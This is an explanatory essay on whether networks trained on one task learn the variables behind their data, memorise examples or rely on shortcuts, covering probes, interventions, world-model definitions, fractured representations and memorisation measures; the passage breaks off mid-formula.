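# Do models trained on a single task learn the variables behind their data, or memorise and take shortcuts?

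## What a model trained on one task could learn

Most machine-learning models learn from one narrow signal. An image classifier adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its labels match the ones supplied with its training pictures. A language model adjusts its weights until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The pictures depend on the shapes and positions of objects, and the text depends on the people who wrote it and the events they wrote about. Training might lead a model to learn these hidden variables, to memorise its examples, or to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer.

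Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask why a network should learn to represent the variables that generated its data, given that networks can often memorise a whole dataset or rely on superficial patterns. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, draw a similar contrast for language models, between learning "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no causal model of the process that produced the text, and learning an internal model of that process. They then study a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

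In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a system, now commonly called Blockhead, that converses competently using only stored answers that a team of people wrote in advance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose taking Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models and looking for evidence against it. They think such evidence exists, though they grant that the models can reproduce large sections of their training text.

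### Variables, tasks and representations

Zhang and colleagues treat a data-generating process as having two steps. Nature, or an experimenter, draws the latent variables z from a probability distribution p(z), then turns them into an observation x = ψ(z). The model receives x but not z. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ψ is invertible, so no two settings of the latent variables produce the same observation. The observation therefore contains all the information about z, however hard it may be to extract.

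Photographs and sentences may not have a definite list of such variables. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) assumes that they do, but describes this assumption as somewhat controversial and close to positing a Platonic reality behind the data; the weaker claim that one can extract features from data has much wider support. This doubt does not apply to synthetic data, because the experimenter specified the process that generates it, which is one reason to study toy images and board games.

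A task assigns a target to each observation, such as the name of an object or the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. The training objective measures the mismatch between the model's outputs and the targets as a single number, the loss, which training reduces. Developers often care little about the task itself and choose it as a proxy task, hoping that solving it well requires knowledge that is useful elsewhere. Next-token prediction is a prominent example, although researchers disagree about whether it is one task or many.

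A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer transforms the list of numbers that the previous layer produced. These numbers are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. In the loosest sense of "represent" that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, whether or not that information affects behaviour. In this sense, a network represents a great deal even before training.

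Training examples follow a probability distribution called the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard practice of testing a model on held-out examples from the same distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays the same, and concept shift, where the rule changes.

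### Eight shapes in eight colours

Suppose an experimenter generates small pictures of single objects. Three latent variables determine what each picture shows: the object's shape (one of 8), colour (one of 8) and position (one of 16). Faint random speckle covers every picture, so no two match pixel for pixel. The label is the shape. In the training set, each shape always has its own colour (every triangle is red, every square is blue), while the position varies freely. The training set therefore contains only 128 of the 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 possible combinations.

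At least four different learners get every training label right. A lookup table stores each training picture with its label and picks one of the eight shapes at random when a picture has no match. A colour reader extracts only the colour and uses it to predict the shape, so it labels a red object a triangle. A shape reader extracts the outline and discards colour and position. A full reader extracts all three variables, keeps them in its representation, and names the object from the shape.

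The table below gives their accuracy at naming shapes in the training pictures and in two sets of new pictures. The last column is for a new question, which a small added classifier answers from what the learner has extracted.

| Learner | Training images | New images, same pairing | New images, colours reassigned at random | "Where is the object?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 6.25% (chance) |
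| Colour reader | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 6.25% (chance) |
| Shape reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.25% (chance) |
| Full reader | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing among eight shapes scores 12.5% on average. The lookup table drops to that level because pictures with fresh speckle don't match any it has stored. The colour reader still classifies new pictures correctly as long as each shape keeps its usual colour. Once colour is independent of shape, a triangle is red one time in eight, so the colour reader labels it correctly only that often. If the experimenter instead gave every shape a fixed wrong colour, the colour reader would score zero. Recolouring is a covariate shift, since the shape still determines the label.

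Position has sixteen values, so a blind guess is right 6.25% of the time. The pictures stored in the lookup table contain the positions, but the table has not extracted them. Anyone who wanted positions from the lookup table, the colour reader or the shape reader would have to train again on the pixels.

### What the training loss leaves open

All four entries in the column for training images are the same, and the loss measures only that column. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about tasks in general. They call any function that gives the right target on all the data a realisation of the task. Some realisations compute the answer directly from x. Others, written g∘Φ, first compute a representation Φ(x) and then apply g to it. All have zero training error, so task performance gives no reason to expect one over another.

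In the coloured-shapes world, training fixes the label for 128 combinations and leaves 896 open. Each open combination could receive any of eight labels, so 8⁸⁹⁶ labellings, a number with 810 digits, fit the training data perfectly. The shape reader follows one of these labellings and the colour reader follows another. Because the data fit them all equally well, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on functions of a certain kind, must determine which one it learns.

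An ordinary test set can expose a model that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on new pictures with the same pairing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small example. The training pictures showed stars only at the top right or bottom left and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A model could sort them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and any of these rules would also pass a test on similar pictures. A standard fully connected network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

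The same training procedure can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. They found that arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, changed how vision, medical imaging, language and health-record systems behaved on specially designed stress tests without changing their ordinary test scores.

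The shape reader and the full reader are harder to tell apart. They give the same answer on every picture anyone could generate, so no test of shape naming can separate them, even on shifted data. They differ only in their internal representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how large such a difference can be in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The network's output is ŷ = W₂W₁x and its hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to Qh but leaves the output the same.

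Their general solution also has a term for input directions that the task does not need. The first layer may pass these into the hidden layer, with the second layer cancelling any interference, or it may leave them out. This is the linear counterpart of keeping or dropping the object's position. Overall, the weights can vary so much that Braun and colleagues could choose ones that solve a categorisation task perfectly while the hidden representations, when plotted, form the outline of an elephant. Further constraints remove most of this freedom. In the solution with the smallest weights, the unneeded directions are absent from the hidden layer, and the training data alone determine how similar any two hidden representations are.

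### Trained networks on similar tests

Some trained networks do rely on colour alone. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures that recombined these features. There were three classes, so a model that reads only one feature must score exactly one third when the label follows any other. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored near 100% when the label followed colour and 33.3% when it followed any other feature. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied most on colour but learned the other features to some extent.

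Real networks can fall between the pure types. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, rendered 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on subsets in which colour and shape each predicted the label. A simple classifier could then identify the colour almost perfectly from the activations of AlexNet, a convolutional network. It was considerably less accurate on shape, and in some layers less accurate than when it used activations from the same network before training.

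Nobody can list the latent variables behind a language model's training text, but researchers can still test competing explanations against each other. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Models keep a surprising share of their accuracy on MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, when every noun is removed. They might recognise items from their training text, or they might rely on cues in the remaining words, such as a negation that tends to go with "contradiction".

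With the nouns removed from MNLI, systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance. They kept 14 to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote items to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new items that none of the models can have seen, which rules out recall. All eight language models still held up better on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues, and the advantage reversed when the researchers removed the function words that carry those cues. This is good evidence that the models use cues on MNLI, but it may not extend to models that reason before answering. The only such model in the study, Grok 4.7, kept similar shares on MNLI and ANLI (43% and 38%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

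### Reuse and failure

A developer who trains on a proxy task hopes for the result in the last column of the table. Hermann and Lampinen note that engineers routinely use networks trained to classify photographs, or the language model BERT, as the starting point for other work. If the network resembles the full reader, the developer can train a small classifier on some labelled examples to answer a question about position. If it resembles the shape reader, the position is missing from the representation, and the developer can't tell this from a perfect score on shapes.

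Besides requiring extra training, a shortcut can make a model perform badly under distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess about a patient from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, still describe modern language models as brittle on data unlike their training data.

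Zhang and colleagues prove that, in one setting, a rule that recovers the latent variables generalises beyond the training distribution while the simplest direct rule fails. The latent variables are d bits, each +1 or −1. In training at most r of them are −1 at once, while in testing every combination is equally likely. The target is the parity of q chosen bits, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. Both rules are perfect on the training distribution. But if q is large enough and knowing the latent bits simplifies the task enough, the simplest rule that maps observations directly to answers has a mean squared error above 1 in testing, which is worse than always answering 0. A rule that works from the recovered bits has an error of 0. The condition about simplification matters because representing the underlying variables may make some tasks harder, such as predicting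 the brightness of a single pixel.

More data of the same kind would not reveal that a model is relying on colour instead of shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if all the training environments share a shortcut correlation, nothing in the data shows that the feature is unstable. A model that relies on colour would keep its perfect training score after a million more red triangles, but would lose it if the data included one green triangle with the correct label.

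## What counts as having learned a variable

Telling the shape reader from the full reader means looking inside the network, and it is less obvious what to look for there. "The network has learned position" can mean at least four things:

- Position is decodable: a probe can read it off the activations.
- The network uses position: changing it inside the network changes the output to match.
- Position shapes new learning: given a few examples of a new task that depends on position, the network settles on a rule about position.
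- The network holds position as one reusable part, separate from the other variables, and every computation that needs position draws on that part.

A network can pass any of these tests and still fail the next one. For example, position can be decoded from the full reader, but an experimenter could change the position encoded inside the network without changing any of its answers.

A network may also use a variable for one task but barely use it when trained on another. For example, suppose a network sees objects with two shapes and two colours, written s and c, each +1 or −1. Its hidden layer holds the pair (0.1s, c), and its output multiplies the first number by 10, which gives s. Flipping the sign of the first number flips the answer, so the network uses shape. A new output is then trained on the frozen hidden layer to answer another question about shape, such as whether the object would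 roll, from a few examples in which shape and colour still go together. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss, finds the smallest weights that fit the examples, about 0.10 on the shape number and 0.99 on the colour number. Colour is ten times larger in the activations, so it supplies 99% of the new answer. If an object whose correct answer is +1 is recoloured, the new output is −0.98. Researchers test for this kind of failure with fine-tuning experiments such as the inductive bias probe, which checks whether a network's extrapolations on small new tasks follow the supposed variable.

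Finally, a variable can help a network learn new tasks even if the network doesn't represent it in a single place. Suppose a network represents shape in two separate groups of units, one for objects in the left half of the picture and one for objects in the right half. It quickly learns to answer a new question about shape if the examples come from both halves. If they all come from the left half, the weights on the group for the right half never change, so the network has to learn to answer the same question again for objects on the right.

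### How a probe works

Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe. To test for position, the experimenter freezes the trained network, picks a layer, and runs perhaps 10,000 pictures through it. For each picture, she records the layer's activations h and the true position, which she knows from generating the picture. She then fits a small classifier, s = Ah + b, that computes a score for each of the sixteen positions and predicts the one with the highest score. Training adjusts only A and b, and for a layer of 512 units, A contains 16 × 512 = 8,192 weights. She tests the probe on new pictures and compares its accuracy with guessing.

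The result applies to that layer and those pictures. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, position might be linearly readable when a picture contains one object but not when it contains two.

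### Why a high score can mislead

The variable may have been just as easy to read in the input, before the network processed it. If the toy pictures show bright objects on a dark background, and the sixteen positions are separate squares of a grid, a linear classifier can find the object from the raw pixels with 100% accuracy by adding up the brightness in each square.

The same thing can happen with much less obvious variables. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Trained embeddings place countries and their capitals, for instance, in a regular arrangement, but simple linear projections of raw counts of which words occur together already come close to it. Other researchers have found linear representations of geography inside language models,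 and Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the models learned them in any interesting sense.

Their other example is a dynamical system with n hidden variables that evolve by a fixed smooth rule. A network receives a single measurement at each step, and its activations contain the whole hidden state. But Floris Takens showed in 1981 that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive measurements (seven for three hidden variables) already contain a smoothly distorted copy of that state. The network may therefore have done little more than store a series of measurements.

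A probe can score highly even on a network with random weights, because random weights mix up the input without destroying most of the information in it. Hermann and Lampinen guard against mistaking such a score for evidence of learning by comparing their results with those from an untrained AlexNet.

A strong probe may also compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose two units hold two bits, a and b, each +1 or −1, and the variable of interest is their product. No weighted sum of a and b has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe fails. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply the bits and score 100%, even though the network never combined them. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, but with enough units, even a linear probe can pick out many simple aspects of the data that the network never uses.

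The easiest remedy is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network, and count only the improvement over both. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a different check in 2019, the control task. Suppose a probe has to read each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. If it does almost as well as on the real task, the high score on the real task is weak evidence about the network. Li and colleagues suggest a variant in which the experimenter replaces the network's early layers with a random function and checks whether an equally simple probe can still recover the variable.

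### Changing the variable inside the network

None of these checks shows that the network uses what the probe reads, because the later layers might depend only on other activations. An intervention tests this directly. The experimenter edits the activations until the probe reads a different value, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that value.

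In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. When they fixed this unit at zero while the network generated text, human judges rated the text as negative, and when they fixed it at one, the text came out positive. A later paper questioned how much the unit matters to the network's predictions, though Li and colleagues consider that paper's results unclear.

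Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take up a similar requirement from recent philosophical work: an internal feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and the model uses it in a way that explains the model's success. Their main example is a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. When Anthropic researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because no normal text activates the feature that strongly. It would be more convincing if changing the feature from one ordinary value to another produced the answer that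 fits the new value.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each position in the text has its own activations, which each layer updates. An edit to one position in one layer leaves the original information intact elsewhere, and later layers can restore it. Li and colleagues use this to explain why edits to the Othello network worked better across several layers than in one.

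### A definition of "world model"

Li and colleagues combine these checks in a definition. Let W be the world and α the process of observation that turns it into the network's input X. The network computes its output Y in two stages: f₁ takes X to the activations Z, and f₂ takes Z to Y. A world model is a simplified description M of the world, together with a function φ that derives the description from the world and a function g that reads it off the activations. The two must agree:

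φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Both functions must also be simple by a standard set beforehand, for instance that g is linear and φ is easy for a person to understand. Without this restriction, any function of the activations would count, because one could define φ as whatever that function returned. For the review network, W includes the reviewers and their feelings, M is the writer's sentiment, φ is a human reader's judgement of it, and g reads off a single unit.

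Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function reads M off the raw input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function reads M off the output, since it would be no surprise for a network trained to report sentiment to represent sentiment. It is *causal* if M determines some varying aspect of the output:

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

Here h extracts the aspect, such as how positive the generated text sounds, and φ₂ gives the value that M implies for that aspect. The world model is causally complete if M determines the whole output, but Li and colleagues expect this only in synthetic tasks. They also allow the equations to hold approximately, so a network can satisfy the definition and still rely partly on crude heuristics. In a general-purpose system they expect at most a local world model, which works only for some inputs.

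The definition requires that M can be decoded from the network and that the network uses M. It does not require the network to learn new tasks in terms of M, keep M in one place, or predict what an action would do to the world.

Lookup tables are a hard case for this definition. Li and colleagues mention a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a stored list, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition excludes this program, but for reasons that have little to do with the list. Pieces in tic-tac-toe never move or change sides, so the board is a linear function of the moves and doesn't count as learned. It doesn't count as emergent either, because the program outputs it.

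Neither reason applies if the game is Othello and the table returns the legal moves instead of the board. The board is not a linear function of the moves, because a move can flip other pieces, and it cannot be worked out from the list of legal moves. Suppose the table has a row for every possible opening of ten moves, and one hidden unit per row that switches on when the input matches that row. A linear function from these units to the board exists, because it can store one board for each unit. The board, together with whose turn it is, determines the legal moves. So on every input it can receive, the table satisfies the equations for a learned, emergent and causally complete world model.

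Good experimental practice still detects the lookup table. A probe trained on half the openings fails on the other half, because it has never encountered their units. The table also fails the random-function check, because a linear readout would work just as well if openings were assigned to units at random. Li and colleagues also recommend testing the causal equation on activations that no input produces, such as two units each switched on halfway, for which the table has no sensible entry. The definition requires only that a simple readout exists. A stricter version would also require that a probe trained on part of the data can find a readout that works on the rest.

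### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) study how a network organises what it has learned, and hypothesise that training on one fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, like the two copies of shape above. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in an image generator also changes the foliage in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which represents each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

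The researchers' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit also has an activation at every pixel, so the researchers can draw each unit's activations as a picture and compare networks unit by unit.

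Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from fifteen at a time. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and recombined the networks that produced those pictures. The networks started small, and the algorithm occasionally added units and connections. Visitors could continue from pictures that others had published, and nobody set an overall target. They bred thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

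Kumar and colleagues rearranged each of these three networks into standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layered architectures from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels, to reproduce each network's picture. The trained network's skull was effectively identical to the evolved network's.

The hidden units differed between the evolved and trained skull networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Its units produce only 24 distinct pictures, because the rest repeat earlier ones. In the trained network, the units show a disorderly patchwork, much of it fine-grained pattern that does not resemble a skull, and the left and right sides do not match until the output layer. The butterfly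 networks differed in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens the mouth and changing another closes an eye. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings the stem. Similar changes to the trained networks distort the skull and break its symmetry, or change the colour of the apple's stem along with the background. They chose examples that showed both kinds of network at their best and released the full set.

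They attribute much of the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before anything resembled a skull, and later networks inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the skull and learned the two sides separately. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives the hypothesis a causal interpretation, in which two representations can agree on all observed outputs and still disagree under intervention.

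### Objections and replies

The linear networks of Braun and colleagues raise the possibility that the trained skull network would look as orderly as the evolved one after a change of coordinates. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer of the trained network along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and found it only slightly less disorderly. When they changed weights along random directions, which favours no particular coordinates, the evolved network's picture still varied coherently and the trained network's still became distorted. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the disorder, though random directions could miss a few well-organised ones. The evolved networks' unusual mixture of sine, Gaussian and other units doesn't explain it either, because gradient descent produced similar disorder in networks built entirely from the more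 common ReLU units, which output max(0, x).

A network that draws one picture also seems a poor guide to a language model. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture is the network's entire behaviour, so it should be compared with everything a language model can do, not with a single answer. That corrects a misunderstanding, but the skull network still differs from a language model in an important way, because it trains on every input it will ever receive and has no need to generalise. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might learn to represent symmetry once because that would be more efficient, and Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility. They add that data will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge, where new ideas matter most.

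Their direct evidence on large models is thin. In three trials with each set of objects, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but always got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake. As they acknowledge, its outputs alone can't show whether it had unified its arithmetic or just covered more cases.

Three pictures is also a small sample. Kumar and colleagues cite a systematic 2018 study of Picbreeder, which found that well-factored networks were common there. That study covers more evolved networks, but it adds no comparisons with gradient descent.

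The comparison also changes more than the learning algorithm. The evolved networks descend from ancestors that drew many different things, and people chose which ones survived at each step. Since people like symmetry, and a network whose mutations look good gets more chances to be chosen, the evolved networks received information that gradient descent never had. Kumar and colleagues largely accept this description, and think the open-ended search may matter more than NEAT. They cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce particular Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Its networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters whatever the algorithm. On this reading, the evolved networks aren't single-task learners. They show that a better-organised solution exists, but not that training on one task could find it.

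### Later tests

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, who helped propose the hypothesis, tested whether organisation affects later learning. They built a network by hand that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single later weight can change the slope on both sides. They trained other networks of the same size to fit |x| from examples. Then they retrained every network on positive x alone, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times, and measured the error on negative x. The hand-built network forgot much less, provided the slope changed in small steps. Its advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't fit the symmetry.

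The evolved picture networks also did better than the best conventionally trained ones at preserving the rest of a picture when Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them on one region. The first targets came from changing single weights in the evolved networks, which favoured those networks. With new targets from an image-editing model, the evolved skull network still forgot less in the end. However, its advantage in pixel error took 26 to 67 rounds to appear, and some of the new targets worked less well than others.

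An experiment in which gradient descent trained both networks is more persuasive. During initial training, Lehman and Stanley added a loss term that rewarded left-right symmetry in the hidden units of a butterfly network. This reduced forgetting by an average of 47% over 20 runs, while rewarding the wrong symmetry (top to bottom) increased it. Organisation therefore affected later learning in this experiment, although the experimenters had to know in advance which symmetry to reward.

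Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), again including Lehman and Stanley, tried to remove that requirement in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and penalised the first when the reconstruction was poor. Some butterfly networks became visibly more regular, though the result depended on the random starting weights. They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 problems. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the median run reached 99% accuracy on the other half after 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. In one variant, however, a compressing network with fixed random weights also reduced this to 33,000 steps, so some of the benefit may come from the pressure to compress rather than from any regularities the second network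 learned.

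## Memorising the training set

Researchers use the word "memorise" for three different things, so it is ambiguous to say that the division networks memorised their training problems before they learned to solve new ones. The word can mean that a network can fit arbitrary labels, that it gets a particular example right only because that example was in its training set, or that its weights hold information about particular texts beyond what general knowledge of the language would supply.

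### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly relabelled the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They then trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, with the same settings as for the true labels. It got 100% of the random training labels right and 9.78% of the test labels, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network got 85.75% of the test labels right. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

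Zhang, Bengio and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d inputs each. The network reduces each example to a single number z = a·x, with a chosen so that no two examples share a value. It has n hidden units of the form max(0, z − b), with one threshold b below the smallest z and one in each gap between neighbouring values. The example with the smallest z activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The output weights can therefore be set in order, each correcting the output for one more example without changing it for the earlier ones.

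These results rule out the explanation that networks do well on new data because they are too limited to fit anything except a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents it as a puzzle that the learning algorithm generalises well even though it isn't restricted to a simple class of models. But the results don't show that networks memorise real data. Random labels contain no rule, so a network can fit them only by storing them. In the coloured-shapes world, the lookup table is the only one of the four learners that could fit random labels. A network that can behave like the lookup table may still resemble another learner when the labels are shapes.

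A network can also learn a pattern and store the exceptions to it. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them and still learned from the signal that remained. Test error rose steadily as the share of random labels grew. Networks learn something about the pictures even when all the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first can help a network learn a later task on new pictures, though under some conditions it hurts because the later layers have become too specialised.

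### Simple patterns first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise to find out what networks do with real labels. They reasoned that if a network memorised its data like a lookup table, every example should be equally easy to learn. They trained a network for one pass through the data from 100 random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real handwritten digits, many examples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With random noise in place of the digits, the examples differed only about as much as chance would predict. Adding examples also lengthened training much more on noise than on real data, where old examples help to predict new ones.

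Arpit and colleagues found more direct evidence by randomising between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracking accuracy on held-out pictures. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made random labels harder to fit but had little effect on accuracy on real data.

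This is good evidence that networks don't learn real data mainly by brute force. It doesn't rule out that they store some of it, since Arpit and colleagues define memorisation as whatever networks do when trained on noise and don't measure it for individual real examples. A network that learns simple patterns first can also learn the wrong ones, because a spurious feature such as colour can be the simplest pattern available.

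### The influence of one example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation one example at a time. For a training procedure A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without i]

The probabilities are over random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 98 of 100 networks trained with a certain photograph of a bobsled label it correctly, but only 12 of 100 trained without it do. The photograph's score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. A more typical photograph might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks can learn to classify it from the other photographs of bobsleds.

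In the coloured-shapes world, the lookup table scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 on every training picture, while the colour reader, the shape reader and the full reader all score about zero. The measure therefore detects storage, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from a rule that works everywhere.

Removing examples one at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. They could then compare accuracy on any picture between the networks trained with it and those trained without it. The difference was at least 30 percentage points for about 32% of the ImageNet pictures. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The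 pictures with the largest differences were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Most of the memorising happens before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training pictures had memorisation scores above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang then took one network trained on all the pictures, froze its representation, and retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 pictures then scored above 0.25, because the frozen representation already placed the odd pictures near the rest of their class. Researchers who test a probe on training pictures could therefore mistake stored labels for a learned variable.

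### Why rare cases may require memorising

Removing the memorised pictures made the networks worse, which is surprising if memorising is just a failure to generalise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had offered an explanation, which runs as follows:

1. Data contain many distinct kinds of case. Most of the kinds are rare, but together the rare ones make up a large share of the data.
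2. One kind says little about another, so a learner can't classify a kind accurately until it has seen an example of it.
3. A finite training set contains many kinds exactly once, and those kinds will make up a noticeable share of future cases.
4. A learner that meets a lone example can't tell whether it represents a rare kind or is an outlier or a labelling mistake.

A learner therefore has to fit lone examples, including the useless ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy.

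For example, suppose half of all pictures belong to common kinds, and the other half is spread evenly over 5,000 rare kinds, each making up one picture in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, about 1,840 of the rare kinds appear exactly once, and these kinds will make up 18.4% of future pictures. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that ignores lone examples and guesses the labels of those kinds loses about 16.6 percentage points of accuracy. Some lone examples may be mislabelled, but fitting them lowers accuracy only slightly if few future pictures resemble them.

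Much depends on the assumption that learning one kind of case helps little with another. Whether this holds depends on what the learner represents. A green triangle is a new kind of case for a learner that represents colour, but just another triangle for one that represents shape. A learner that recovers the right variables has fewer cases left to memorise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical setting matches typical datasets, and that memorising can hurt performance when many labels are wrong.

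Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by looking for pairs of pictures in which a memorised training picture made a particular test picture easier to classify. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test pictures, 1,298 of which were paired with only one training picture. On CIFAR-100, removing the training pictures in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point drop on the whole test set. Some of this effect reflects flaws in the datasets, since the strongest pairs were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in different photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also handle new combinations of the rare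 cases it has memorised.

### How much text a language model stores

Language models need a different measure, because they can produce a training text without having stored it. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" with the correct 31 digits may remember the line or may have worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by asking how much a model helps to compress a text x, beyond what general knowledge would allow:

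unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

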